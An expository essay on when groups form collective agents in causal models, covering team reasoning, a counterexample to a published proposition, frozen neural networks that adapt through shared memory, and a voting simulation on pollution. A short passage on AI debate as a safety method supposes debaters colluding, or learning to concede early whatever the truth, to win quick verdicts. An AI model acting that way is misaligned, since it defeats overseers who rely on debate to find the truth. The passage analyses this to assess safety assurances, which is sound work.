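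This approach accounts for what the members don't know, but it assumes that they can settle on a joint plan. In Jørgensen and colleagues' example, a forgetful player who plans both actions in advance chooses 1 twice. If she instead controls only her current action and takes the other as given, choosing 0 twice is also stable. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* shows this difference in the diagram by giving a player who randomises once over whole policies an extra decision variable, with arrows to all of her other decisions. A player who decides separately each time doesn't have this variable.

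### Team reasoning

The economist Michael Bacharach proposed an explanation of how people can settle on a joint plan without communicating. A player who reasons as a member of a team works out which combination of actions is best for the group and then does her part, whereas one who reasons as an individual decides what to do based on what she expects the other player to do. In Jørgensen and colleagues' original example, the best combination is for both to choose 1, so two team reasoners never get stuck at 0.

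In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007), Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden defined an intention as collective if it results from team reasoning. They argued that some earlier accounts, based on what each member intends and believes about the others, would also attribute collective intentions to players in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Two players who both choose 0 know what the other is doing and intend to do their own part, but each is only responding to the other.

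One objection is that a player who knows what would be best for "us" still doesn't know what to do unless she expects the others to reason the same way. If player 2 chooses 1 with probability w, player 1 expects 2w from choosing 1 and 1 − w from choosing 0, so choosing 1 is better only if w is above 1/3. Bacharach allowed for members who might not reason as a team, and Sugden held that team reasoning requires some assurance that the others will take part. These replies make the theory more plausible, but a team reasoner then needs beliefs about what the other members will do, much as an individual reasoner does.

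Critics also ask why a rational person should think in terms of "we". Bacharach treated this largely as a question of psychology, since some situations make people see themselves as members of a group. This may explain why people coordinate, but it doesn't show that rationality requires them to. Team reasoning also doesn't resolve ties. If both matched outcomes are worth 2, two team reasoners can agree that "we" should match and still choose different actions.

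It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether people are using team reasoning. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to choose at random. Choosing 1 then has an expected payoff of 1, compared with 0.5 for choosing 0, so player 1 chooses 1 without thinking about the group. To distinguish this player from a team reasoner, an experimenter could change the shared payoffs to these:

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
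|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two team reasoners would both choose 0 and earn 3. If each player instead expects the other to choose at random, player 1 expects 1.5 from choosing 0 and 2 from choosing 1, so it chooses 1. Player 2 expects 2.5 from choosing 0 and 1 from choosing 1, so it chooses 0. With these choices, they earn 2.

Changing the payoffs wouldn't distinguish team reasoners from first movers with accurate belief models. When all the players have the same utility and there are no ties, both kinds always choose the best combination. Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion depends only on how a group behaves, so both pairs count as collective agents in these cases. Gold and Sugden would say that only the team reasoners have a collective intention.

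## When can a collective agent be ruled out?

Every group considered so far has at least one member that adapts its decision rule. If members that never adapt could not form a collective agent, an engineer could rule one out by inspecting each member. In Proposition 16, Jørgensen and colleagues give conditions under which this test is supposed to work. They present the proposition as a first example of such a theorem and call for a more complete theory.

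### Independent mechanisms

Many physical mechanisms stay the same when others change. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, countries differ in how much of their land is high up, but air temperature depends on altitude in the same way everywhere. Agents' decision rules aren't independent in this way. Kenton and colleagues point out that methods that assume independence may therefore go wrong on data about people or from AI systems that are still learning.

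Jørgensen and colleagues use a narrower notion, in which a variable has an independent mechanism if that mechanism takes the same value in every context. A traffic light on a fixed timer has one, because its timing stays the same however many cars arrive. Other mechanisms may still depend on it. For example, drivers may choose another route if the town changes the timer.

A device with an independent mechanism can still act differently on different nights, like a heater that switches on whenever it is cold.

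### The proposition and its proof

Suppose that a simple model is a strong mechanised abstraction of a detailed one, and that the variable S* in the simple model represents the group's decision. The members are the detailed variables that match S*. The proposition has two further conditions:

- Every member has an independent mechanism. If dᵢ(c) is member i's decision rule in context c, then dᵢ(c) = dᵢ(c′) for all contexts c and c′.
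- The value mapping for the group's inputs loses no information. If x and x′ are different values of the detailed inputs, then τ(x) ≠ τ(x′).

The conclusion is that S* is not a non-trivial agent, because the group's behaviour, given its inputs, is the same in any two contexts of the simple model:

P*(S* | parents of S*; c₁) = P*(S* | parents of S*; c₂)

A greenhouse with two devices shows how the proof works. The heater switches on if one sensor reads "cold", and the sprinkler switches on if another reads "dry". Both sensors take readings before the devices act. The simple model combines the two readings into one input and the two switches into one decision, without losing any detail. The harvest depends on the weather, the switches and the crop.

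1. **Choose two contexts in the simple model.** In one, the greenhouse contains tomatoes and half the nights are cold. In the other, it contains spinach, which the heater ruins, and nine nights in ten are cold. Because the abstraction is strong, some change to the detailed model produces each context.
2. **Compare the devices' behaviour in the detailed model.** Neither device's rule has changed. On a cold, dry night, both devices switch on with probability 1 in both contexts. The same is true of every other pair of readings: the devices do the same thing whatever the crop.
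3. **Translate the inputs and actions.** Each value of the group's input corresponds to exactly one pair of readings, so these probabilities carry over to the simple model's input. The mapping for actions may lose information. If the simple model recorded only how many devices were on, that number would still have the same probabilities in both contexts.
4. **Apply the abstraction equation.** The simple model must give the same probabilities as the translated detailed model, so the group's rule is the same in both of its contexts.

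Because this holds for any two contexts, the group follows the same rule in all of them. A gardener who wanted a good harvest would turn the heater off for the spinach, but the devices keep heating.

The condition on inputs is necessary because summarizing the inputs can make a fixed rule appear to adapt. Suppose the simple model records only how many of the two readings require action. When exactly one does, the night is either cold and wet or warm and dry. If cold, wet nights are nine times as common as warm, dry ones, the heater is on with probability 0.9. In a climate where the proportions are reversed, the probability is 0.1. The group's rule in the simple model therefore changes with the climate, even though both devices follow the same rules as before.

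The abstraction also has to be strong. Otherwise a modeller could add a context that no change to the greenhouse could produce and stipulate that the group would behave differently there. The simple model would then contain an agent that adapts, but only in a situation that nobody could test.

The proof doesn't use utilities or rationality relations, so a group whose rule never changes is not a non-trivial agent relative to any goal or any way of choosing. It may still be a trivial agent. For example, the devices play best responses to a utility that rewards heating whenever it is cold and watering whenever it is dry, because their fixed rules maximise that utility in every context.

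### An actor that follows the scores

The second step of the proof assumes that members with fixed rules behave the same way whenever the group's inputs are the same. This is true in the greenhouse because the group's input includes everything the devices read. But the proposition doesn't require this, and without it the conclusion can be false. The counterexample and two repairs below are not in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper.

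In the original version of the learner that chooses between two articles, the actor doesn't read the critic's scores when it acts, and its rule adapts to the critic's. In a modified version, the actor reads the scores and follows a fixed rule, showing the article with the higher score, or article 1 if they tie. The critic still adapts, but its developers train it on visitors who see articles at random, so it learns the true click probability for each article and can't make its task easier by steering the actor.

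As before, the actor shows article 1 and switches to article 0 if the click probabilities for moderate and extreme visitors swap. But now it follows the same rule throughout.

Now leave the critic out and keep only the action, the visitor's views and the click. This coarse model meets every condition of the proposition:

- It is a strong mechanised abstraction. It gives the right probabilities after any change to the articles' effects or to the click probabilities. The coarse action has two possible rules, "show article 0" and "show article 1", and a developer can produce either by making the actor ignore the scores.
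- The coarse action has no inputs, so the mapping has no information to lose.
- The actor, which is the only member, follows the same rule in every context.

Proposition 16 is false as stated. It implies that the coarse action is not a non-trivial agent, but the action switches from article 1 to article 0 when the click probabilities swap, and it always maximises clicks. It is therefore a non-trivial agent that plays best responses with clicks as its utility.

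The proof fails at its second step. Because the coarse action has no inputs, this step requires the actor to show each article with the same probability in every context, but the probability that it shows article 1 falls from 1 to 0. The critic's adaptation affects the actor through the scores, which the coarse model omits.

| Simple model | What happens to the group's rule when the click probabilities swap | Proposition 16 as stated |
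|---|---|---|
| Keeps the scores as an input to the actor's decision | It remains "follow the scores" | Correctly rules out a non-trivial agent |
| Merges the actor and critic into one decision | It changes from article 1 to article 0 | Doesn't apply, because the critic adapts |
| Leaves out the critic | It changes from article 1 to article 0 | Wrongly rules out a non-trivial agent |

One way to repair the proposition is to add a condition on inputs. Everything a member reads must either match one of the group's inputs or come from another member. The members must also not influence the group's inputs, because an input they influence is evidence about what they did, and the strength of that evidence can depend on mechanisms outside the group. With this condition, the second step of the proof is valid.

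The other repair is to require the intervention mapping to translate the rules that the members actually follow. In the counterexample, the mapping can't translate the actor's rule, "follow the scores". Suppose it translated this rule as "show article 1". If a developer then fixed the actor at its existing rule and swapped the click probabilities, the real actor would show article 0, but the coarse model would predict article 1. The mapping therefore has to leave this rule out, which Jørgensen and colleagues' definition allows.

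If the mapping translates the members' actual rules, the proposition holds even without the conditions on inputs. Fixing members at rules they would follow anyway changes nothing in the detailed model, so by the abstraction equation, fixing the group at the translated rule changes nothing in the simple model either. Since this is true in every context, the group always follows that one rule.

### Where a group with frozen weights can adapt

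Most AI systems in use are neural networks whose weights stay the same between updates, so each network is a fixed function from its inputs to its outputs. A group of such networks can still adapt in several ways, so fixed weights alone aren't enough to rule out a collective agent by Proposition 16.

**Retraining.** Developers may update the weights using data from deployment, which makes a network's decision rule depend on how the world works. Rewriting instructions or replacing networks that do badly can have a similar effect, even if no weights are updated. The independence condition therefore holds between such changes, but not over a period that includes one.

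**Memory and context.** A network with fixed weights may read a record of its own earlier actions and their results. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note that people can teach language models some things through the prompt, the text a model reads before it responds. The model's function from text to response stays the same, but once the model has read about a change, it can respond appropriately.

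One network may act on what another has written in a message or shared store. Neither network needs its own memory for this, so an engineer who tests each one separately may find that neither adapts, even if the two adapt together.

Suppose a delivery firm uses two frozen networks. The first processes a camera image and writes in a shared file which of two roads is open. The second reads the file and sends the van along that road. A landslide then closes one of the roads for the season.

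| | East road open all season | West road open all season |
|---|---|---|
| First network writes | east | west |
| Second network's choice if the file says "east" | east | east |
| Second network's choice if the file says "west" | west | west |
| Road the van takes | east | west |

In a model that includes the image and the file, both networks follow the same rules in both seasons. A simpler model might contain only the choice of road and whether the parcel arrives. The decision in this model has no inputs, so its rule is just "east" or "west", and the rule changes with the landslide. This makes the pair look exactly like one agent that wants parcels to arrive. Here again, the members have independent mechanisms, but the simpler model leaves out what they read.

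The simple model correctly predicts where the van goes as long as the same road stays open all season. If the open road changed from day to day, the model would fail because it can't represent a route that depends on the day's conditions.

Leaving out an observation can therefore turn a reaction into an adapted rule, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' bandit example.

Memory can have the same effect in experiments with repeated trials. Suppose a single network chooses the road and keeps a log of failed trips. If the experimenter erases the log before every trial, the network may always try the east road first, but if she keeps the log, it may switch to the west road after a few failures. A model of one trial doesn't contain the log from earlier trials, so it would represent the switch as a change of decision rule. She therefore has to decide which procedure matches how people will use the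 network.

The speed of adaptation also matters, since a message can redirect a group within seconds, whereas retraining may take weeks. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring this speed with mechanism interventions on different timescales. They contrast someone who dresses more warmly on a cold day with a species whose fur thickens as it evolves. Similarly, a group of networks could appear fixed in an hour-long test but adapt over a month.

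| Where the adaptation happens | What changes | Is each member's rule independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The weights, the instructions or the choice of networks | Only between changes |
| Memory or context | What a network reads about its own past | Yes, if the model includes the record as an input |
| Messages or a shared store | What a network reads from others | Yes, if the model includes the messages as inputs |

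### Using the proposition as an assurance

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could provide assurance about debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate depends on the systems being opponents, because if they colluded, they could form a collective agent with an aim other than truthful argument.

An assessor who wanted to rely on the proposition, with the added condition on inputs, would have to verify several things about the debaters:

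- **Their rules stay fixed.** Nobody retrains them, edits their instructions or replaces them during the period the assurance covers. The rules must also be independent in every context, so a sample of tests isn't enough.
- **The list of inputs is complete.** It must include the question, any memory, the results of any searches, and every file that the debaters can read. They may read each other's arguments, because these come from other members.
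- **They don't influence the group's inputs.** If a judge comments between rounds and the debaters read the comments, their arguments affect one of their own inputs. The assessor could count the judge as a member, but a human judge adapts, so the proposition would no longer apply.
- **The simple model is a strong abstraction.** It must make correct predictions after every change that the mappings can translate, and every setting of its mechanisms must correspond to a possible change in the real system.

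The requirement to keep all the information in the inputs is hard to meet with language models, which may read many pages of text. Changing one word can change a response, so the group's input in the simple model would have to be about as detailed as the original text. An assessor who had verified all this would already know that the debaters' joint behaviour is a fixed function of what they read. The proposition then adds little except that combining fixed rules gives another fixed rule.

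Even a valid assurance wouldn't show that the debaters are safe. Suppose training rewarded both of them whenever the judge reached a verdict quickly, and they learned to take turns conceding early, whatever the truth. After developers freeze the weights, the debaters could keep doing this on every new question. They would not be a non-trivial agent, because they would not change their rules if early concessions started to slow the judge down. But the debates would be useless for finding the truth. As with a single frozen policy, the goal-directed adaptation happened during training, which the assurance doesn't cover.

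The proposition also gives no partial assurance. If one debater adapts even slightly, the independence condition fails, and Jørgensen and colleagues give no bound on how much the group's behaviour could then change. A failed condition isn't evidence that a collective agent exists, either. The two players with a shared payoff both adapt, but if they play best responses, they can get stuck at the worse equilibrium, so they aren't a collective agent.

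## How well does treating voters as one agent predict what they do?

A coarse model either meets the definition of a mechanised abstraction or doesn't, but many groups resemble a single agent only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore ran a simulation to measure how closely a country whose citizens vote behaves like one decision-maker. Two players with the same payoff can fail to form a collective agent. In the simulation, by contrast, the members of the group want different things.

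### Countries that vote on pollution

The simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. The smallest country has 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and citizen i of country c has the utility

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. The number a measures how much the citizen gains from her country's pollution (through cheap energy, for example), b how quickly those gains tail off, and d how much she minds pollution worldwide. All three numbers differ from citizen to citizen. An intervention reduces a for some or all citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

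The coarse model replaces the citizens of each country with one agent, whose utility has the same form: A·q − B·q² − D·Q². This agent takes the other countries' pollution as given. A little more pollution brings it a gain of A − 2Bq per unit and a loss of 2DQ, so it stops where the two are equal:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

Adding up this equation over all the countries gives the total in equilibrium:

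Q = ½·(sum of A/B) ÷ (1 + sum of D/B)

Only the ratios A/B and D/B matter, since doubling A, B and D together changes nothing.

Suppose two countries each have A/B = 4 and D/B = 0.5. Total emissions are then ½ × 8 ÷ 2 = 2, and each country emits 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a tax lowers the first country's A/B to 3, total emissions fall to 1.75. The first country now emits 1.5 − 0.875 = 0.625, and the second emits 2 − 0.875 = 1.125. The tax doesn't apply to the second country's citizens, but their country emits more because the first emits less.

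### Three voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues compare three ways of turning citizens' wishes into a decision. To see how they differ, suppose the first country has three citizens. All three have b = 1 and d = 0.5, but their values of a are 2, 3 and 7. The second country still has A/B = 4 and D/B = 0.5.

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their utilities and the country chooses the emissions level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens and the state give citizens an incentive to report truthfully. The three citizens' utilities add up to 12q − 3q² − 1.5Q², which has A/B = 4 and D/B = 0.5, so the country emits 1.

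Under median voting, each citizen names her preferred level and the country adopts the middle one. Here the citizen with a = 3 names the middle level, so the country behaves as if its A/B were 3. Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, and the winners' utilities determine the outcome.

| Rule in the first country | Its effective A/B | First country emits | Second country emits |
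|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 3 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Dictator with a = 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Dictator with a = 3 | 3 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Dictator with a = 7 | 7 | 2.125 | 0.625 |

The country model is an exact abstraction under VCG because adding utilities of this form gives another utility of the same form. A, B and D are the sums of the citizens' values of a, b and d. A tax lowers A by the sum of the reductions in a and does not change B or D, so adding the changes in the citizens' preferences gives the change in the country's. The country can have a goal that none of its citizens has. In the example, it acts on an A/B of 4, while the citizens' values of a/b are 2, 3 and 7.

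A tax that cuts the third citizen's a from 7 to 4 lowers the VCG country's A/B from 4 to 3, but it doesn't affect the country that uses median voting, because the middle citizen is still the same person with the same wishes. When citizens also differ in b and d, a different citizen can become the middle one as other countries change their pollution. Someone who cares a lot about the world total will want her own country to cut back when others pollute more, while her neighbour may not. One fixed utility of this form may then fit the country only roughly.

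### Learning a surrogate model

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a detailed simulation. The idea of judging surrogates by causal abstraction comes from Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*. They define the error of an approximate abstraction by comparing the two sides of the abstraction equation:

error = average over interventions m of the distance between P(τ(V); m) and P*(V*; ω(m))

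An earlier definition used the largest distance instead of the average. Averaging lets a policymaker give more weight to the interventions she is likely to use, but Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate with a low average error may still be badly wrong about some interventions.

As a case study, Dyer and colleagues simulated an epidemic among individuals on a grid. Their surrogates track only how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered. They trained one set of surrogates on epidemics without lockdowns and another on epidemics with and without them. For the most accurate type of surrogate, training without lockdowns made the error more than five times as large on a test set that included lockdowns. In one example, the surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. On epidemics without lockdowns, that surrogate was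 slightly more accurate than the one trained on both, so anyone who tested only on those epidemics would have chosen the surrogate that is worse at predicting the effects of lockdowns.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this approach to a model with agents. They give three reasons such a surrogate might be useful: the detailed system may be a black box that nobody can rerun, its equilibria may take a lot of computation to find, and researchers can use a model with countries as agents to answer questions such as how one country would react to another's new policy.

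They fit the country model in two steps. First, they estimate each country's D/B by taxing only the citizens of other countries, ten times, and measuring how the country's pollution changes with the world total. Then they train a neural network to predict each country's preferences, expressed as A/B, from the tax-induced reduction in a for each of the 1,000 citizens. They use the equilibrium formula to convert these A/B values into predicted pollution levels. They train the network on 1,000 sets of taxes and test on another 500 generated in the same way.

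The baseline forecast always predicts the pollution levels there would be without the taxes. The errors below are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Baseline's error | Country model's error | Country model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

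For scale, if every citizen had the midpoint values of a, b and d, the five countries would emit about 8.3 in total before any tax. The errors for VCG and median voting are therefore very small. The random dictator prediction is worse than one that ignores the taxes, even though Jørgensen and colleagues helped the network somewhat by setting each country's D/B to its citizens' average. Estimating D/B from outcomes would have biased it, because a dictator who likes pollution raises both the country's emissions and the total.

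### What the errors measure

Jørgensen and colleagues call the example a "proof of concept" and say that they put simplicity before realism. The example does show that the method can work. Under VCG, where the true country-level preferences are known, the procedure recovers D/B exactly and A/B closely, with an average error for the largest country of 0.107 on a value of roughly 20. But their abstract also describes the results as "quantitative assessments of the degree of collective agency", a description that is harder to defend. The criticism and the stricter tests that follow are not in their paper.

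The difficulty is that the equilibrium equation also works backwards. Rearranging it gives

A/B = 2·(q + (D/B)·Q)

So for any pollution levels, and any non-negative values of D/B, there are values of A/B that make those levels an equilibrium. In the two-country example, a modeller who wrongly assumed that neither country minds world pollution could still fit the outcomes perfectly:

| | Emissions | A/B if D/B = 0.5 (true) | A/B if D/B = 0 (false) |
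|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| After the tax on country 1 | 0.625 and 1.125 | 3 and 4 | 1.25 and 2.25 |

In the false model, the second country's A/B rises from 2 to 2.25, although nothing has happened to its citizens. This is the only sign that the model is wrong. The network can make such changes because its inputs for each country's A/B include the taxes on every country's citizens. A low error therefore doesn't show that the estimate of D/B is right. It also can't show whether taxes leave D/B unchanged under median voting, which Jørgensen and colleagues assume and describe as an empirical question for their results.

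The same argument applies to every deterministic voting rule. If the taxes determine the pollution levels, they also determine values of A/B that reproduce those levels exactly, though the network may fail to learn them. The errors of 0.062 for VCG, where the abstraction is exact, and 0.142 for the median must therefore come entirely from imperfect learning. The median is probably harder to learn because it isn't a simple sum.

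A country could choose its dictator by a fixed formula, such as the last digit of the total tax. An exact translation would still exist, but the network would be unlikely to find it from 1,000 examples, so the country would score badly.

The random dictator rule does badly for a related reason. The outcome depends on a lottery whose result isn't given to the network, and no single forecast can be close to 0.25, 0.625 and 2.125 at once. The baseline error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules, which suggests that the lottery affects pollution much more than the taxes do. Yet after each draw, every country behaves exactly like a single agent with the dictator's utility. A coarse model with a chance node for the draw that all the countries observe would reproduce the probability of every outcome. The rule with the worst score is therefore the one under which a single person's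 goals govern each country. The score measures how well the taxes predict pollution, not how much a country resembles an agent.

### Stricter tests

One remedy is to let each country's A/B depend only on taxes on its own citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a mechanised abstraction would already require this if the coarse model had a separate utility mechanism for each country, matched with the utilities of that country's citizens. But their diagram has a single utility node for all the countries, so the mapping can make a country's A/B depend on taxes on any country's citizens. The first step of their procedure also relies on the restriction, since it treats a country's A/B as constant while only foreigners pay the taxes, but the second step drops it.

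To see what the restriction would catch, suppose there are three countries and the first copies the second. The second and third are ordinary agents with A/B = 5 and D/B = 0.5. A tax lowers A/B to 4 in whichever of these two it affects.

| Citizens taxed | Emissions of countries 1, 2 and 3 | A/B that fits country 1 if D/B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Country 3's | 1.1, 1.1, 0.6 | 5 |
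| Country 2's | 0.7, 0.7, 1.2 | 4 |

The copying country passes as an agent that weighs its own benefits from pollution against the world total if the mapping is unrestricted. It fails under the restriction because its own citizens never pay a tax and no fixed values of A/B and D/B fit all three rows.

Economists face the same problem when they test how firms compete. *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, by Fenske, Quah and colleagues, tests whether firms that choose quantities are in equilibrium. It assumes that each firm's costs stay the same while demand varies, because if costs could change freely between observations, those changes could explain away behaviour that doesn't fit. *Testing Firm Conduct*, by Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues (2023), relies on changes unrelated to the unobserved part of a firm's own costs, such as changes in its rivals' costs. A tax on foreigners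 plays the same role for a country.

The restriction still isn't enough. Suppose officials in one country ignore the rest of the world and pollute more whenever their citizens pay a pollution tax. The country passes with D/B = 0 and A/B equal to twice its emissions. To exclude this case, the modeller would have to limit how taxes can affect A/B, for example by requiring that a pollution tax never increase a country's taste for pollution.

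The baseline, a forecast that ignores the taxes, is also easy to beat. A better comparison would be a network of the same size that predicts pollution directly from the taxes, without modeling agents. If that network did equally well on the 500 test cases, assuming that countries are agents would not have made the predictions more accurate.

The country model should predict better than the direct network when something happens that was not in the training data. Suppose a treaty fixes the second country's emissions at 2 instead of 1. If the first country has A/B = 4 and D/B = 0.5, the country model predicts that it will cut its own emissions from 1 to about 0.67. The direct network has no input for a treaty, so it can't make a prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues hope to answer questions like this with such models. Dyer and colleagues' lockdown results suggest that success on familiar interventions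 is weak evidence of success on new ones.

### Two countries or one bloc

Even a model that passes these tests may have the wrong number of agents. Suppose the two countries in the first example secretly form a bloc that maximises the sum of their utilities, with B = 1 in each. Each then emits about 0.67 instead of 1, because the bloc counts the harm to both populations. But two separate countries that cared twice as much about world pollution, with D/B = 1, would emit the same amounts, and would respond in the same way to every tax that lowers A and to a treaty that fixes one country's emissions.

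A different intervention distinguishes separate countries from a bloc. The second country's emissions are held at 0.67 while a campaign makes its citizens care twice as much about world pollution, raising its true D from 0.5 to 1. If the countries are separate, the first has no reason to react and still emits 0.67. If they are a bloc, the first cuts its emissions to 0.4 for the sake of the second country's citizens. The simulation changes only a, so its data could not settle this kind of question.

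Tests for collusion between firms use a similar contrast. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) builds two statistical predictors, one from the features of a firm's own products and one that adds the features of its suspected partners' products, and compares how well they work to infer whether the firms are colluding. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol, 2020) designs a test for a regulator who sees prices and outside shocks but doesn't know the firms' utilities. The choice of data matters as much here as in the pollution game. When Duarte and colleagues compared five models of how manufacturers and retailers set yogurt prices, some commonly used sources of variation had essentially no power to distinguish the models.

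## Does the answer depend on how the model is drawn?

Before running an experiment, a modeller must decide which variables to include, which utilities an agent may have, and how to translate changes to a group into changes to a simpler model. Each choice can affect whether she finds an agent. Sometimes the different answers are compatible descriptions of one system. In other cases the choices leave her so much freedom that finding an agent means very little.

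### Three models of a thermometer

Kenton and colleagues use a simple example to show how the choice of variables matters. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not.

Suppose a modeller includes all three variables. If the workshop interpreted blueprints differently, or people measured temperature on another scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint. The discovery procedure therefore labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the reading a utility.

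If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is how the workshop turns a blueprint into an instrument, which doesn't depend on the scale. Without it, the mechanism is the probability of each kind of thermometer, which does depend on the scale.

If she instead leaves out the correctness of the reading, she finds that the designer adapts the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the utility.

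| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In general, if a model omits a utility but includes its direct causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. If a model omits a decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and find all three models of the thermometer reasonable. None of the models makes a false prediction. But the thermometer adapts to the scale only because its designer does, so the model without the blueprint could mislead someone who expects the object being modeled to make the "decision".

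Kenton and colleagues also give rules for choosing variables. The modeller must know how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism. A variable's values must cover every possible outcome without overlapping, and one variable's value must never logically rule out a value of another. A model of the pollution game with separate variables for each country's emissions and for the world total would break the last rule, because five countries that emit 1 each can't emit 9 in total. These rules exclude some bad models, but they don't determine which of the three thermometer models to use.

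Two models can even contain exactly the same information but have different arrows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with a circuit, which we can think of as a lamp with four switches in two pairs. A pair matches if its two switches are in the same position. The lamp is on if both pairs match or if neither does.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds arrows by changing one variable and fixing all the others, so its results depend on what the others are. Suppose one model records whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, and the lamp depends on both. A second model records whether the left pair matches and whether the two pairs agree, and the lamp depends only on whether they agree. When an experimenter changes whether the left pair matches in the first model, she leaves the right pair alone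 and the lamp changes. In the second, she has to keep whether the pairs agree fixed, so the right pair changes too and the lamp stays as it was.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency is always relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments. To ask whether something is an agent, an observer must first separate it from its surroundings, and nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They also claim that in some cases one plausible choice of causal variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. The thermostat seems to be such a case, since a model that includes its design process contains an agent but a model of the finished device doesn't.

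Once the modeller has chosen her variables, experiments determine which of them adapt, so agency still isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are correct. The modeller has to report her variables along with the result.

### Which utilities fit the behaviour

Choosing the utility is harder, because any behaviour fits many utilities, including a constant one. Jørgensen and colleagues relate this to a well-known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

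Testing more contexts can reduce the number of candidates. Suppose a mouse gets a crumb for certain if it goes left. If it goes right, it gets a piece of cheese with probability r and otherwise nothing. We can set the utility of getting nothing to 0 and the utility of cheese to 1, because multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding the same number to each never changes the best response. If r is 0.9 and the mouse goes right, the crumb could be worth anything up to 0.9. If the experimenter gradually lowers r and the mouse switches to going left when r reaches 0.3, the crumb is worth 0.3.

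But this calculation assumes that the mouse prefers cheese to nothing. A mouse with a constant utility could behave exactly the same way, and no further experiment would rule out that possibility.

Jørgensen and colleagues' condition that an agent be non-trivial doesn't exclude it either, because the condition doesn't restrict the utility, as we saw with the recommender's click predictor. Asking only whether a variable is a non-trivial agent relative to some utility is therefore the same as asking whether its behaviour changes. The definition becomes informative when someone proposes a particular utility and checks it.

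A stricter condition, which Jørgensen and colleagues don't propose, would require the utility to explain the change. If d(c) is the decision rule in context c, there would have to be two contexts for which

EU(d(c′); c′) > EU(d(c); c′).

This condition means that keeping the old rule in the new context would have made the agent worse off. In the original example, the cheese moves from the right to the left. A mouse that kept going right would find it less often, so the mouse is an agent relative to cheese. It is not an agent relative to a constant utility, because keeping the old rule would not make it worse off.

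Even this condition lets a modeller combine people who have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a baker in Lyon and a plumber in Osaka each maximise their own profit, and neither affects the other. A single agent that maximised their total profit would make the same choices, whatever happened to the price of flour or pipes, so the two are a collective agent by Jørgensen and colleagues' definition. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, because no chain of terminal arrows connects the baker's decision to the plumber's.

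Under this definition, the baker and the plumber count as one agent only if the model leaves out cases in which they affect each other. Suppose the plumber moves into the flat above the bakery. If the baker starts work at four in the morning, he earns 3 more, but the plumber loses sleep and earns 5 less. The baker starts at four, whereas an agent that maximised their total profit would start later.

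### How much work the mapping does

Jørgensen and colleagues put almost no restrictions on the intervention mappings. For example, suppose a committee of three people chooses between plan 0 and plan 1 using a faulty voting machine that selects plan 1 if an odd number of members vote for it. A modeller represents the committee as one agent that picks the plan it prefers, and her model only has to predict which plan the committee picks. She translates the members' preferences into a committee preference by treating the committee as preferring plan 1 if an odd number of its members do.

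| Members who prefer plan 1 | Machine selects | Preference assigned to the committee | Majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | plan 0 | plan 0 | plan 0 |
| 1 | plan 1 | plan 1 | plan 0 |
| 2 | plan 0 | plan 0 | plan 1 |
| 3 | plan 1 | plan 1 | plan 1 |

The model predicts the committee's behavior correctly every time, but it would do so for any voting machine, because the mapping computes what the committee will do and then assigns it a preference for doing that. In the pollution study, the neural network that translates taxes into countries' preferences is similarly flexible.

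A modeller could exclude this mapping by requiring that an extra supporter never make the committee less keen on a plan. The mapping breaks this rule when the number of members who prefer plan 1 rises from one to two. The definition doesn't include any such rule, so the modeller has to choose one and defend it.

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have a similar problem when they use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. In the strictest version, each variable in the algorithm must match its own set of neurons. *Parasite Features* (2026) explains that other versions allow the network to encode the information less directly. The researcher then uses an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the network's internal activity into new variables, and matches those to the algorithm's variables.

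To test the match, she runs the network on one input but replaces part of its redescribed activity with what it would have been on another input. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the test succeeds.

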